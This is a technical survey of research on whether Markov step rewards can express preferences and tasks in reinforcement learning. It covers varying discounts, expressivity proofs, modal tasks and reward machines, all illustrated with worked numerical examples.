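The two groups of researchers draw different conclusions from nearly the same mathematics. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that rewards alone may not be enough to represent memoryless preferences, because each step also needs a multiplier. Bowling and colleagues allow the discount in a "cumulative sum" to vary between steps, so they count the same preferences as support for the reward hypothesis.

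Sutton's sentence includes no discount, which favours the stricter reading. Bowling and colleagues offer a version in which the designer multiplies each reward by the discounts of all earlier steps before sending it, so the agent only has to add the rewards. But then the reward for a step depends on what came before, so in general it is no longer Markov.

### Why a fixed discount can fail

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued that a rational agent's discount may vary with the state and action. In Pitis's main example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with high, middle and low paths. At each step it can stay on its path or drop one level, but it can never climb. The table gives the values Pitis assigns to seven plans, and the values they get from rewards with a fixed discount of 0.9.

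| Plan | Assigned value | Value with a fixed discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| Start on the middle path and drop at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start on the middle path and drop after one step | 70 | 70 |
| Start on the high path and drop twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start on the high path and drop twice after one step | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 | −30 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | −20 |

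The first five values determine the rewards. Waiting one step on the middle path before dropping lowers the value from 80 to 70, so the reward for that step is 70 − (0.9 × 80) = −2. On the high path it is 60 − (0.9 × 70) = −3. Repeated for ever, these rewards have discounted sums of −20 and −30, so the middle path ranks above the high path when it should rank below it. Any other fixed discount γ below 1 gives the same wrong order, because the reward on the middle path is always larger by 10(1 − γ).

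A varying discount solves the problem. Suppose staying on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5. Staying there for one step before dropping is then worth 25 + (0.5 × 70) = 60, and staying forever is worth 50. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 make the corresponding values 70 and 0.

The best plan, dropping to the low path immediately, still has the highest value under the fixed discount. Pitis proves more generally that for any fixed discount below 1, some reward function makes the agent's best policy optimal and gives it the right value. The errors are in the values of worse plans, but they can still affect choices. Suppose a walker on the high path is afraid of the low one and considers only staying or dropping one level for good. With the fixed discount, staying is worth −30 and dropping −20, so the walker drops. With the varying discount, staying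 is worth 50 and dropping about −2, so staying is better. Pitis takes such errors seriously because an agent with a complicated goal may never find the best policy.

Pitis's argument uses the four axioms and three more. The most important is dynamic consistency, which requires that choosing an action not change how an agent ranks its plans for afterward. The argument leads to the same kind of recursion, except that the discount can exceed 1. For example, suppose a walker trying to stay on the high path has a 50% chance of slipping to the middle path on each attempt. After slipping, the walker drops to the low path. With a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2 for each attempt, the plan's value U satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. The value is finite because the walker is almost certain to slip eventually.

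Even a discount that varies between steps can't represent every time preference. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) studies discounts that depend on elapsed time. Some of these violate stationarity, meaning that delaying two rewards equally can change which one is preferred. The recursion can't represent this unless each step records when it happens, because γ(t) is the same no matter when step t occurs.

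### Which comparisons a goal includes

The axioms cover only finite histories, but a policy may run forever. Bowling and colleagues therefore compare two policies by cutting off their histories at later and later steps. One policy is at least as good as another if, after some step, its distribution over histories is at least as good at every cutoff. Among policies with a long-run average reward per step, the one with the higher average ranks higher, because its total reward eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Policies with equal averages can also rank differently. Collecting 100 once and then 1 per step has the same long-run average as collecting 1 at every step, but its total stays about 100 higher.

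Some policies cannot be ranked this way. Suppose that, without discounting, one policy has running totals of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, while another's total is always 1. The lead changes at every step, so neither policy's total eventually stays at least as high as the other's. Complete preferences over histories therefore don't guarantee complete preferences over policies.

Abel and Ho describe eventual preference as a natural choice, but only one of several. Pitis instead uses horizon continuity, which requires that if an agent follows one plan for n steps and then switches to another, the value approaches that of the first plan as n grows. The far future therefore eventually stops mattering, which excludes totals that keep oscillating.

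Bowling and colleagues also define goals without reference to any environment, so that some work is left for intelligence. If a goal were simply a policy, an agent would only have to execute it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the reward hypothesis is trivially true for such a goal, as long as the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The designer can give a reward of 1 for each action that follows the policy and −1 for every other action.

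The drawback is that a goal has to include a ranking of histories that may never occur. Suppose nobody can change craft after the first year. Only AA and BB are then possible, and a reward of 5 for every year at either craft gives both the right value. The person's preferences still violate the fifth axiom, because they also rank AB and BA. So a violation doesn't prove that rewards will fail in a particular environment. Pitis objects to ranking impossible sequences at all, and gives the example of a chess player asked to evaluate the same opening move played over and over.

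Pitis also doubts that single trajectories are the right things to rank. If a driver takes an icy mountain road and arrives safely, it is unclear whether we should judge the trip by what happened or by what could have happened. Pitis avoids the question by ranking prospects, which pair a starting state with a policy, before any of the risks are resolved. Bowling and colleagues rank histories but judge a policy by the full distribution of histories it produces, so possible crashes also count against the icy road.

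### When two reward functions mean the same thing

Abel and Ho treat rewards as a notation for preferences and compare reward functions to sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but describe the same event. Similarly, two reward functions can have different numbers but represent the same preferences. For example, doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged.

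Whether other changes matter depends on which comparisons we care about. Without discounting, adding 5 to the reward for every year raises the value of all two-year histories by 10, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. But it makes a second year more attractive compared with stopping after one. In the Markov reward theorem, the empty history has a value of 0, so a positive reward means a step is better than nothing happening. Adding a constant would therefore change the preferences over histories, even where it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

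Abel and Ho also discuss reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress towards a distant goal. Suppose a runner preparing for a marathon gets 5 points for every five minutes taken off a practice time. The runner can then collect points forever by alternating between slow and fast days. Subtracting 5 points for every five minutes lost prevents this, because the points gained and lost over a cycle add up to zero. Each extra reward is then the difference between the potentials of two states. In 1999, the computer scientist Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards of this form leave the best behaviour unchanged. They can still change the value of a history that stops partway, because the runner's practice times at the start and the end may differ.

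### When having a choice is valuable

All these results assume that a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, no matter who or what selects the outcome. Many reinforcement learning methods depart from this assumption by using a softmax policy and adding a bonus for randomness. A softmax policy chooses each action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the value of taking that action and β controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. The bonus is the entropy of the choice divided by β. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across the actions, and for n equally likely actions it is the natural logarithm of n.

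Suppose three actions are each worth 1 and β is 1. The agent chooses each with probability one third. The average value is 1 and the bonus is about 1.10, so having this choice is worth about 2.10. A lottery that imposed the same three outcomes with the same odds would be worth only 1, and this difference violates independence.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by restricting where independence applies. It still covers lotteries between fixed plans, where all the randomness comes from the environment. Where the agent itself chooses, two other requirements replace it:

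- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values. In addition, an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
- Monotonicity: a better action gets a higher probability, and improving an action never makes the whole choice less valuable.

Pitis proves that, with at least three actions, an agent meets these requirements exactly when it uses the softmax policy and the entropy bonus for some positive β. The proof also assumes that the usual recursion applies when a step leads to another choice. In the example, removing one of the three actions lowers the bonus from log 3 to log 2, a loss of about 0.41. The action's probability is 1 − exp(−β × loss), which gives the correct value of one third.

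Pitis's agent would fall outside the framework of Bowling and colleagues even without the independence axiom. They define a goal as a ranking of distributions over histories, so two situations that give every history the same probability must be equally good. But Pitis's agent can prefer making a choice to having it imposed, even when the probability of each history is the same either way. A history records what the agent did but not what else it could have done, so no reward computed from the history alone can represent this preference.

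Pitis takes the value of choosing as a premise and admits that the axioms don't explain it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is also implausible when some actions are nearly the same. If a language model can give eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other, the softmax policy chooses one of those ten about 91% of the time. With β = 1, the bonus is about 2.40, compared with 0.69 for two replies, although the paraphrases add hardly any choice.

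The axioms also do not determine β. A smaller β makes the bonus larger, but Pitis shows that it never increases the expected return the agent actually collects and may reduce it. Pitis therefore thinks the designer should decide whether an agent should value its own ability to choose.

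## Which tasks can no step reward express in a given environment?

The Markov reward theorem covers rankings of all finite histories, including ones that may never happen. A designer working with one environment has an easier job, because the rewards only need to work there. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks are still impossible to express. They fix the environment's states, actions and transitions, where the agent starts, and the discount factor. The designer can choose only the rewards, which must be Markov.

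### Three ways to describe a task

The simplest description of a task is the policy that performs it best. As we saw, rewards can always express that much, but Abel and colleagues think this leaves out too much. Their example is a small grid with a goal square and a fire. The instruction to reach the goal quickly identifies the best policy, but doesn't settle whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still for ever. They therefore study three richer descriptions:

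- A set of acceptable policies. A reward function realises this task if all the acceptable policies have the highest possible expected return and every other policy has a lower one.
- An ordering of policies. The designer ranks some or all of the policies, and the expected returns have to agree with every comparison the designer makes.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. Here the returns of the trajectories themselves have to agree with the ranking.

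All returns count from the starting state. The policies are deterministic, meaning that they always choose the same action in the same state.

### Different actions in two rooms

Each description includes tasks that no Markov reward can realise, and one small example proves this for all three. Suppose a robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall, whatever it does. In each room it can mop or polish. The designer wants it to mop one room and polish the other, but doesn't mind which room gets which. The acceptable policies are therefore MP (mop the kitchen and polish the hall) and PM (the reverse), while MM and PP are unacceptable.

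The robot starts in the kitchen. With a discount factor of 0.9, its kitchen visits have a total weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26, and its hall visits have a total weight of about 4.74. The value of MP is therefore

V(MP) = 5.26 × r(kitchen, mop) + 4.74 × r(hall, polish).

The other three values have the same form, so

V(MP) + V(PM) = V(MM) + V(PP),

because each side contains the same four terms. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No rewards can achieve this.

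Using a different discount factor changes the weights but not the equation. Abel and colleagues add that changing the rule for how the robot moves between the rooms doesn't help either. As a ranking of two-step trajectories, the task is the same as a preference for varying steak and chicken, which violates temporal gamma-indifference.

Miura (2023) explains this geometrically in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its expected discounted visits to each state-action pair. A reward function can score every good policy above some threshold and every bad one below it exactly when the smallest convex region around the good points doesn't intersect the one around the bad points. In the two-room task, the point halfway between MP and PM is also halfway between MM and PP, so the regions intersect.

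A range of returns can still separate the acceptable policies from the others. If each act of polishing earns 1, the expected returns are 0 for MM, 4.74 for MP, 5.26 for PM and 10 for PP, so the acceptable policies are those with a return between 2 and 8. Miura expresses this range with two rewards and a minimum for each. But an agent that maximises the return would polish both rooms, so the range only works if the agent has a different objective.

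### Always moving in the same direction

In another example from Abel and colleagues, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction. The state is the agent's current square, and the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down.

If the agent can start in any square, the policies "always go left" and "always go up" can both be optimal only if left and up are both optimal moves in every square. A policy that goes left in some squares and up in others is then also optimal, even though it zigzags.

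The two-room task fails for the same reason. Abel and colleagues prove that if a reward function realises a set of acceptable policies, you can get from any policy in the set to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. MP and PM differ in both rooms, and changing the action in only one room gives MM or PP, which are outside the set. Always left and always up differ in every square, so changing the action in one square can't turn one policy into the other.

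The starting position matters, however. If the agent always starts in the middle of the grid and never slips, the four straight routes share only the starting square. A reward of 1 for every move that continues along one of these routes, including pushing against the wall at the end, makes the agent move in a straight line. Any other policy that ties with the four straight-line policies differs from one of them only in squares the agent never reaches.

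### States the agent never reaches

Ties between policies that behave identically are a separate problem. Suppose the environment changes so that polishing the kitchen keeps the robot there forever, and PM is the only acceptable policy. PP also polishes the kitchen, so neither policy ever reaches the hall. The two behave identically, so no reward can make PM better than PP.

Abel and colleagues include a case of this kind among their counterexamples but find the two-room type more interesting. Bowling and colleagues point out that two such policies produce the same distribution of outcomes, so the two are equally good under any goal in their framework. Miura excludes these cases by requiring policies with the same expected discounted visits to be either all good or all bad.

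A designer might still prefer PM, for example because someone could carry the robot into the hall. But then the description of the environment was wrong. Once the description includes even a small chance of reaching the hall, a reward of 1 for polishing the kitchen and 1 for mopping the hall makes PM better than PP, so the original failure isn't evidence against adding up rewards.

### Finding a reward or proving that none exists

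Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that find suitable rewards or report that none exist. A policy's expected return is the sum of its discounted visits multiplied by the rewards. The designer can calculate the visits, so only the rewards are unknown, and each comparison in the task becomes a linear equation or inequality. A linear program then searches for rewards that satisfy them all with the largest possible margin ε between good and bad policies. The rewards need upper and lower limits, because otherwise scaling them up could increase the margin indefinitely.

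In the two-room task, the conditions are

V(MP) = V(PM), V(MP) ≥ V(MM) + ε and V(MP) ≥ V(PP) + ε.

Adding the two inequalities gives 2V(MP) ≥ V(MM) + V(PP) + 2ε. The right side equals V(MP) + V(PM) + 2ε = 2V(MP) + 2ε, so ε cannot be positive and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

The algorithm compares each acceptable policy only with the unacceptable policies that differ from it in a single state. With ten states and four actions in each, there are at most 30 of these per acceptable policy. Comparing each acceptable policy with every other policy would take too long, since there are 1,048,576 deterministic policies.

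This is enough because any policy that isn't optimal can be made optimal through a series of improvements, each in a single state. If the optimal policy were unacceptable, a series leading to it from an acceptable policy would at some point go from an acceptable policy to a better, unacceptable one, which the inequalities rule out. Such a series also leads from any unacceptable policy to an acceptable one. The algorithm has checked the last unacceptable policy on the way, and all the earlier ones are worse.

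The method works only if the designer can use any number as a reward. If the designer may use only 0 and 1, finding rewards that fit an ordering of policies is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

### How often do random tasks fail?

To see whether inexpressible tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, with 200 sets for each data point. The environments usually had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. In nearly all settings, step rewards could not express some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the number of acceptable policies rose and as the policies in a set became less alike. The researchers warn that these trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

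The effect of similarity follows from the condition about changing one state at a time. Four states and three actions allow 81 policies, and each policy differs from eight others in exactly one state. If a designer accepts just two policies, picked at random, the chance that they differ this way is 8 in 80. In the other 90% of cases, no reward can realise the pair.

Random sets are a poor guide to how often designers have this problem, because the policies a person finds acceptable usually have something in common. But the experiment shows that the failures aren't confined to a few specially constructed tasks.

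The researchers also tested a looser requirement, under which the acceptable policies must be better than all the others but need not be equally good. Rewards could meet this requirement clearly more often. Suppose the robot may do anything except polish both rooms. If MM, MP and PM are equally good, the equation from the two-room proof makes PP equally good too, so no reward meets the strict requirement. But if each act of mopping earns 1, MM is worth 10, MP 5.26, PM 4.74 and PP 0, which meets the looser requirement. The agent will then try to mop both rooms although the designer has no such preference, but this does no harm if any acceptable policy will do. No reward can express the original two-room task even under the looser requirement, because that proof assumed only that both good policies were better than both bad ones.

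In a second experiment, the researchers had the algorithm design rewards for the grid with the fire. The agent slipped sideways 35% of the time, so they chose two very cautious policies as acceptable. With the designed rewards, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, soon found one of the two. With the usual rewards of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and settled on slightly different behaviour. This is unsurprising, because the designer had to know the acceptable policies in advance and the designed rewards encoded much of that knowledge.

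### Several goals and attitudes to risk

Skalse and Abate (2024) examine three broader families of tasks in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They ask when a Markov reward can reproduce a whole ordering of policies, including policies that choose actions at random. Like Pitis, they care about more than the best policy because an agent may never find it.

Tasks in the first family have several goals, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a task's ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards also does. Suppose a designer ranks policies by their score on whichever of two goals they serve worse. One policy scores 10 on the first goal and 0 on the second, and another scores 0 and 10. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between them gives an average of 5 on each goal, so the coin toss ranks above both policies.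 Under any single reward, the coin toss's expected return would be halfway between those of the two policies, so it could not rank above both.

In the second family, the designer is risk-averse about the total reward, like the person who valued streams by the square root of their sum. Skalse and Abate ask whether the return of a new Markov reward could equal such a function of the original return. They prove that it cannot if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and every sequence of states and actions counts as a trajectory, because if two reward functions rank all these trajectories the same way, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

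The proof uses the fact that a trajectory's weight can be divided between two kinds of step, X and Y, in any proportion. With a discount factor of 0.5, the steps have weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which work like binary digits. Depending on which steps are X and which are Y, X can have exactly 30% of the total weight, or any other share. A ranking of these trajectories therefore contains as much information about the rewards as a ranking of gambles between X for ever and Y for ever.

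Skalse and Abate acknowledge an exception when there is only one route to each final state. Everything that happened before can then be determined from the final state, so the designer can set its reward to bring the total to any desired value. They give this exception little weight because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the rewards might not work elsewhere. But adding a record of the past to the state has a similar effect in other environments, so the result depends heavily on what the state contains.

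### What the agent could have done

In the third family, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, value depends on what is possible as well as on what happens. Their main example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state, which an agent can obey without ever going back.

Suppose a robot starts in a corridor and can enter a room to do some work. In one building the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot for good. The work is worth 1, and being unable to return is worth −5, so entering the room and staying there is worth 1 in the first building and −4 in the second. Doing nothing is worth 0 in both.

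A designer who knows the building can reward entering the room with 1 or −4 as appropriate. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, in any one known environment, an ordinary Markov reward can express a modal task of the kind they define. Modal tasks are therefore not a counterexample to summing rewards in a given environment. But if a task really depends on what is possible, no single reward function expresses it in every environment. The designer has to work out in advance where the robot could get trapped, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments that nobody has mapped.

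Abel and colleagues had also found a task that rewards could express in either of two environments, but that no single reward could express in both. Their example allowed the reward to depend only on the state; if it can also depend on the action, rewarding the prescribed actions works in both environments. Rewarding actions doesn't help with the robot in the room, because it takes the same actions in the same places in both buildings.

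Basing the reward on past events doesn't help either. In both buildings, the robot left the corridor, entered the room and stayed, so any reward calculated from this history must be the same in both, however long the robot's memory is. Memory helps only if past events showed what was possible, for example if the robot had already gone through the door and come back.

Value can also depend on what the agent could have done earlier. Suppose two people each spend two years at craft A, but only the first is free to change crafts after one year. If staying counts as a commitment only when the person could have left, the same history AA might be worth 10 for the first person and 7 for the second. As with Pitis's agent that values having a choice, no value assigned to the history alone can represent both judgements. The designer would have to include in the state whether the person was free to change.

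Skalse and Abate outline a method that would let an agent learn what it could do from each state. Alongside its main task, the agent estimates how well it could do at a side task, such as returning to the start. The reward for the main task depends on this estimate and, in this example, is zero in states from which the agent cannot return.

The same method could discourage an agent from going where it could quickly get into danger. The side task is to reach an unsafe state, with a reward of 1 for getting there and a discount factor of 0.7. The side-task value is 1 when the agent is one step from danger and 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, when it is five steps away. Subtracting this value from the main reward keeps the agent at a distance. Skalse and Abate suggest that this could be safer than penalising only the unsafe states, because a training simulation may underestimate the risk of slipping into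 one. They did not implement or test the method.

### Trajectories, distributions and visits

These examples depend on different facts about a policy. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares seventeen ways of specifying an objective. It counts one as at least as expressive as a second if, in every finite environment, the first can produce every ordering of policies that the second can. The policies may be random, but depend only on the current state. The table gives four of the things an objective can depend on, with an example of each.

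| What the objective depends on | Example |
|---|---|
| The value of each trajectory, averaged over chance | Finish in the craft you started in |
| The distribution over trajectories | Succeed with a probability of at least one half |
| Expected discounted visits to states and actions | Divide your time equally between two rooms, on average |
| The policy itself | Be disposed to mop the hall, even if you never reach it |

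An average of trajectory values cannot express the goal of succeeding with probability at least one half. Suppose three policies succeed with probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Under this goal, the last two are equally good and both are better than the first. But if success is worth more than failure, the third policy has a higher average than the second. If success and failure are worth the same, all three policies tie.

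By contrast, a function applied to an ordinary return can express any objective that averages the values of trajectories. Subramani and colleagues prove this by choosing rewards that give every trajectory a different return, so that the return identifies the trajectory. In the craft example, let a year at A earn 0 and a year at B earn 1, with a discount factor of 0.5. The returns of AA, AB, BA and BB are then 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A function that turns these into 10, 4, 4 and 10 reproduces the original table. Subramani and colleagues doubt that the result has much practical use, because it requires an arbitrary function and, for long trajectories, extremely precise numbers.

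They also prove that objectives based on visits are as expressive as objectives based on distributions over trajectories. If a policy depends only on the current state, you can calculate from its visits how often it chooses each action in each state it reaches. These frequencies determine the probability of every trajectory.

Subramani and colleagues point out that the result fails for policies with memory. For example, the earlier coin tosses between AA and BB and between AB and BA have identical expected visits, but only the first keeps a person in the same craft for both years. An objective based on trajectories can distinguish the two, while one based on visits cannot. If the state records only the year, either plan requires memory, because the second year's choice depends on the first year's.

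Another of the seventeen is linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually reach the goal" or "never leave the room". Each formula is true or false of a whole trajectory, and a policy's value is the probability that the formula is true. An agent with a 0.1% chance of leaving the room at each step will almost certainly leave eventually, so its value under "never leave the room" is 0, while an agent that always stays has a value of 1. With a Markov reward of 1 for each step in the room and a discount factor of 0.9, the two agents' expected returns are about 9.91 and 10. Discounted returns change only slightly when a policy changes slightly, so no Markov reward can rank the agent that always stays above every agent with a positive chance of leaving at each step and also rank all of those agents equally.

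If nothing happens by chance, a temporal logic formula can't rank three policies as best, middle and worst, because each policy makes the formula either true or false. Markov rewards can, for example by giving the policies returns of 3, 2 and 1. Subramani and colleagues found many such pairs of methods, where each can express something the other cannot. They suspect that the most expressive methods are too hard to optimise in general.

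Later research has focused on making such goals learnable. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) converts a class of conditions on endless sequences into a form that existing algorithms can use. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) starts from a reward for the whole trajectory, which usually can't be divided into rewards for the current state and action. One of its example tasks is to do one thing any number of times and then another the same number of times. A fixed-size memory can't keep count if that number has no upper limit.

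## Can adding memory to the state make any trajectory's value a sum?

No Markov reward could make a robot mop one room and polish the other, because the state recorded only which room the robot was in. The state could instead record the whole history so far. Step rewards can then reproduce any values for finite trajectories, even values that depend on order or structure.

### Paying for changes in value

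Write u(h) for the value of a history h, and let the empty history have a value of 0. Whenever a step extends the history from h to h′, pay the difference:

r = u(h′) − u(h).

Over three steps, from the empty history h₀ through h₁ and h₂ to h₃, the rewards add up to

[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + [u(h₃) − u(h₂)] = u(h₃) − u(h₀).

The intermediate values cancel, and u(h₀) is 0, so the return is u(h₃). This is a telescoping sum, and the cancellation works for any number of steps. Since the return equals u on every trajectory, a policy's expected return equals its average u. Bowling and colleagues point out that if rewards may depend on the history, the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern are therefore enough to make the reward hypothesis hold "trivially".

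In the craft example, staying was worth 10 and switching 4. The table doesn't give the value of a single year, so suppose it is 5 at either craft. The first year's reward is then 5, and the second year's is 10 − 5 = 5 for staying and 4 − 5 = −1 for switching. To work out the second reward, we need to remember only whether the first year was at A or B, which takes one bit.

If everyone completes both years, the 5 is arbitrary. If we had valued a single year at 3 instead, the second year's reward would be 7 or 1, and the totals would be the same. The number matters only if someone can stop after one year, because that year is then a complete history. So the totals alone don't determine how much of the value belongs to each year, which is what philosophers who give moments relational value disagree about.

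A discount factor spoils the cancellation. With γ = 0.9, staying would return 5 + (0.9 × 5) = 9.5 instead of 10. To correct this, the designer divides each difference by the weight its step will receive. If k is 0 for the first step, the reward is

rₖ = [u(hₖ₊₁) − u(hₖ)] / γᵏ.

In the second year, the reward is now about 5.56 for staying and about −1.11 for switching, which restores the totals of 10 and 4. But the state must also include the step number, and the rewards can become very large. On the fifty-first step, a change of 1 in value requires a reward of about 194. The correction undoes the discount, so for finite trajectories it is easier not to discount.

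Alternatively, the designer can give no reward until the trajectory is complete, and then give a reward equal to its whole value. In the craft example, the first year's reward is 0 and the second year's is 10 or 4, as it was when we redescribed the second year as "continuing" or "switching". The designer doesn't have to assign values to unfinished histories, but the agent gets no feedback until the end. Some learning systems do work from a single score at the end of an episode.

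Without discounting, the two methods give every complete trajectory the same return. The values of unfinished histories work like the potentials in reward shaping, so a designer can choose them to give useful feedback before the trajectory ends without changing which policy is best.

### How much memory does this take?

If one of ten events happens at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ complete histories. If each has its own value, a computer that writes a billion rewards per second would need more than 3,000 years to list them all. An agent that treats every history as a separate state would also struggle to learn, because it would almost never see the same long history twice, so what it learned in one episode would hardly help in the next. Bowling and colleagues add that a designer or agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such rewards.

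Many tasks need far less memory. If a robot has to fetch a key, open a door and then collect a parcel, all that matters about its past is how many of these stages it has completed in order. That number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the 10²⁰ histories fall into four groups.

Storing only the relevant part of the past is an old idea. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) presented an algorithm that converts a decision problem with history-dependent rewards, written in a suitable form, into an equivalent problem with Markov rewards, which standard planning methods can solve.

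### A reward machine for an ordered task

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines, now a common way to write down such memories. A reward machine has a finite number of memory states. For each combination of memory state and event, it specifies a reward and the next memory state.

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, describe a robot in an office building represented as a 15 by 11 grid. The robot has to visit the left inner office, then the right inner office, and then return to where it started. It earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for these stages.

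| Memory state | Event | Reward | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing done yet | Enters the left office | 1 | 1 |
| 1: left office visited | Enters the right office | 2 | 2 |
| 2: both visited in order | Returns to the start | 10 | 3 |
| 3: finished | Any | 0 | 3 |

All other events give no reward and leave the memory state unchanged. If the robot visits the right office, the left office and the start, in that order, it earns only 1, although it has been to all three places. If it then goes back to the right office and returns to the start, it earns another 2 and then 10.

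This is the telescoping construction with the histories merged into four groups, according to how many stages the robot has completed. Histories in these groups are worth 0, 1, 3 and 13, and the rewards are the differences between these values.

To make the rewards Markov, we combine the robot's square with the memory state. There are 165 squares and four memory states, so the combined state has 660 possible values. On the start square, the reward is 10 in memory state 2 and 0 in the others, so the combined state determines the reward. Bellman's equation and ordinary learning algorithms then work as usual. Krug and Neider use this combination to prove that their version of Q-learning finds an optimal policy in a finite environment under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning, including that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

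An agent that knows the machine can also learn faster. Suppose the robot enters the right office while the memory state is 0, and earns nothing. The agent can work out from the machine that the same move would have earned 2 in memory state 1. It can therefore use a single move to update its estimates for all four memory states.

### Learning the machine from experience

An ordinary reward machine takes named events as input, such as "enters the left office". For each new environment, someone has to write a program that recognises these events. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines avoid that work by using conditions on the raw observation, such as "x is at least 2 and less than 3".

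Krug and Neider also give an algorithm that learns the machine. It starts with a single memory state and compares the rewards the machine predicts with the rewards the agent receives. When they differ, it stores the trajectory as a counterexample. A constraint solver then looks for a machine that reproduces the rewards on all the stored trajectories, trying one memory state, then two, and so on. The user can supply the possible conditions or only a template, such as a rectangle whose sides the solver finds.

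Krug and Neider tested their methods on the office task and on a task that required visiting three corners in order. In the versions with separate squares, the agent reached the best possible score, whether it was given the machine or had to learn it. Q-learning without memory did badly.

They also tested versions of both tasks in which the robot's position could be any point in the building, and a task in which a car has to climb a hill on the right, return to the valley and nearly stop there, then climb a hill on the left. The methods used neural networks here and scored well but not optimally. A standard neural-network learner that received the last 100 states as input did worse, although Krug and Neider had expected 100 states to cover every stage. Evidently, an agent can have the relevant past in its input and still fail to learn from it, while a machine that tracks only the current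 stage makes learning easier.

Some learned machines differed from the original. One had three memory states instead of four but still predicted every reward correctly, because the episode ends when the robot earns the 10 and there are no later rewards to predict. In the continuous office, one learned machine misplaced the edges of a room by up to about 0.002, so it was wrong only when the robot stood almost exactly on an edge.

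This learning method assumes that the same history always gives the same rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025, extended from a 2022 conference paper) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an agent has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to a market, where prices vary. If the same history gives a reward of 0.95 one time and 1 another time, no ordinary reward machine can reproduce both. Even if no history occurs twice, the solver may keep adding memory states to fit chance differences in the rewards.

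A stochastic reward machine gives each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. The learning algorithm accepts a machine if every observed reward is within a known margin of the predicted mean. With a margin of 0.1, for example, a mean of 1 fits both 0.95 and 1. The algorithm then improves its estimates of the means as more data come in. It needs only the means, not the exact distributions, because the agent maximises expected total reward.

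Corazza and his co-authors ran each algorithm ten times on the mining task and on a farming task, in which the agent has to plant, water, harvest and sell. An earlier method that assumes exact rewards ran out of time on both tasks, which they attribute on the mining task to the increasingly large machines it inferred. They also tried repeating each unexpected trajectory several times and averaging the rewards. This was slower on the mining task and got stuck on the farming task, where the same trajectory rarely occurred again. The new algorithm learned the best policy on both tasks. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

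The new algorithm needs noise that is limited in size and doesn't hide real differences. Suppose one transition gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gives a reward between 0 and 1. Every reward from the first could also have come from the second, so the algorithm may treat the two transitions as the same, although their average rewards could be 0.15 and 0.5.

### The smallest sufficient memory

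These algorithms look for the smallest machine that fits the rewards observed so far. Haskell starts from the preferences themselves and asks how much of the past they require someone to remember. In Haskell's theory, two equally long histories can share a memory state if they meet three conditions:

- The present physical situation is the same after both.
- Every plan for the future is exactly as good after one history as after the other.
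- If the same further step follows both histories, the extended histories also meet these conditions.

The second condition requires more than the same ranking of plans. In the earlier ferry example, a traveller who forgot how they had arrived would still be right to choose the hike over the museum. But someone choosing between the ferry and the bus has to know that the hike will be worth 1 after the ferry and 10 after the bus. If both arrivals led to the same memory state, the planner could not give the hike these two different values.

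To see why the third condition is needed, suppose one person has bet 5 on sunshine tomorrow and another has bet 5 on rain, at even odds. Today, every plan has the same average value for both people, because each bet is worth 0 on average. But tomorrow one will win and the other will lose, and if the memory merged their histories today, it would no longer record which bet each person made, so it couldn't be used to work out who should be paid.

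Haskell proves that merging all histories that meet the conditions gives the smallest memory that allows the same preferences to be evaluated step by step. This memory can be computed from any other sufficient memory. In the craft example, a history that ends with a second year at A is worth 10 if the first year was at A and 4 if it was at B. The two first years therefore can't be merged, and the smallest memory is one bit. If the example lasts three years and all that matters is finishing in the craft one started with, a person has to remember the first year but can forget the second.

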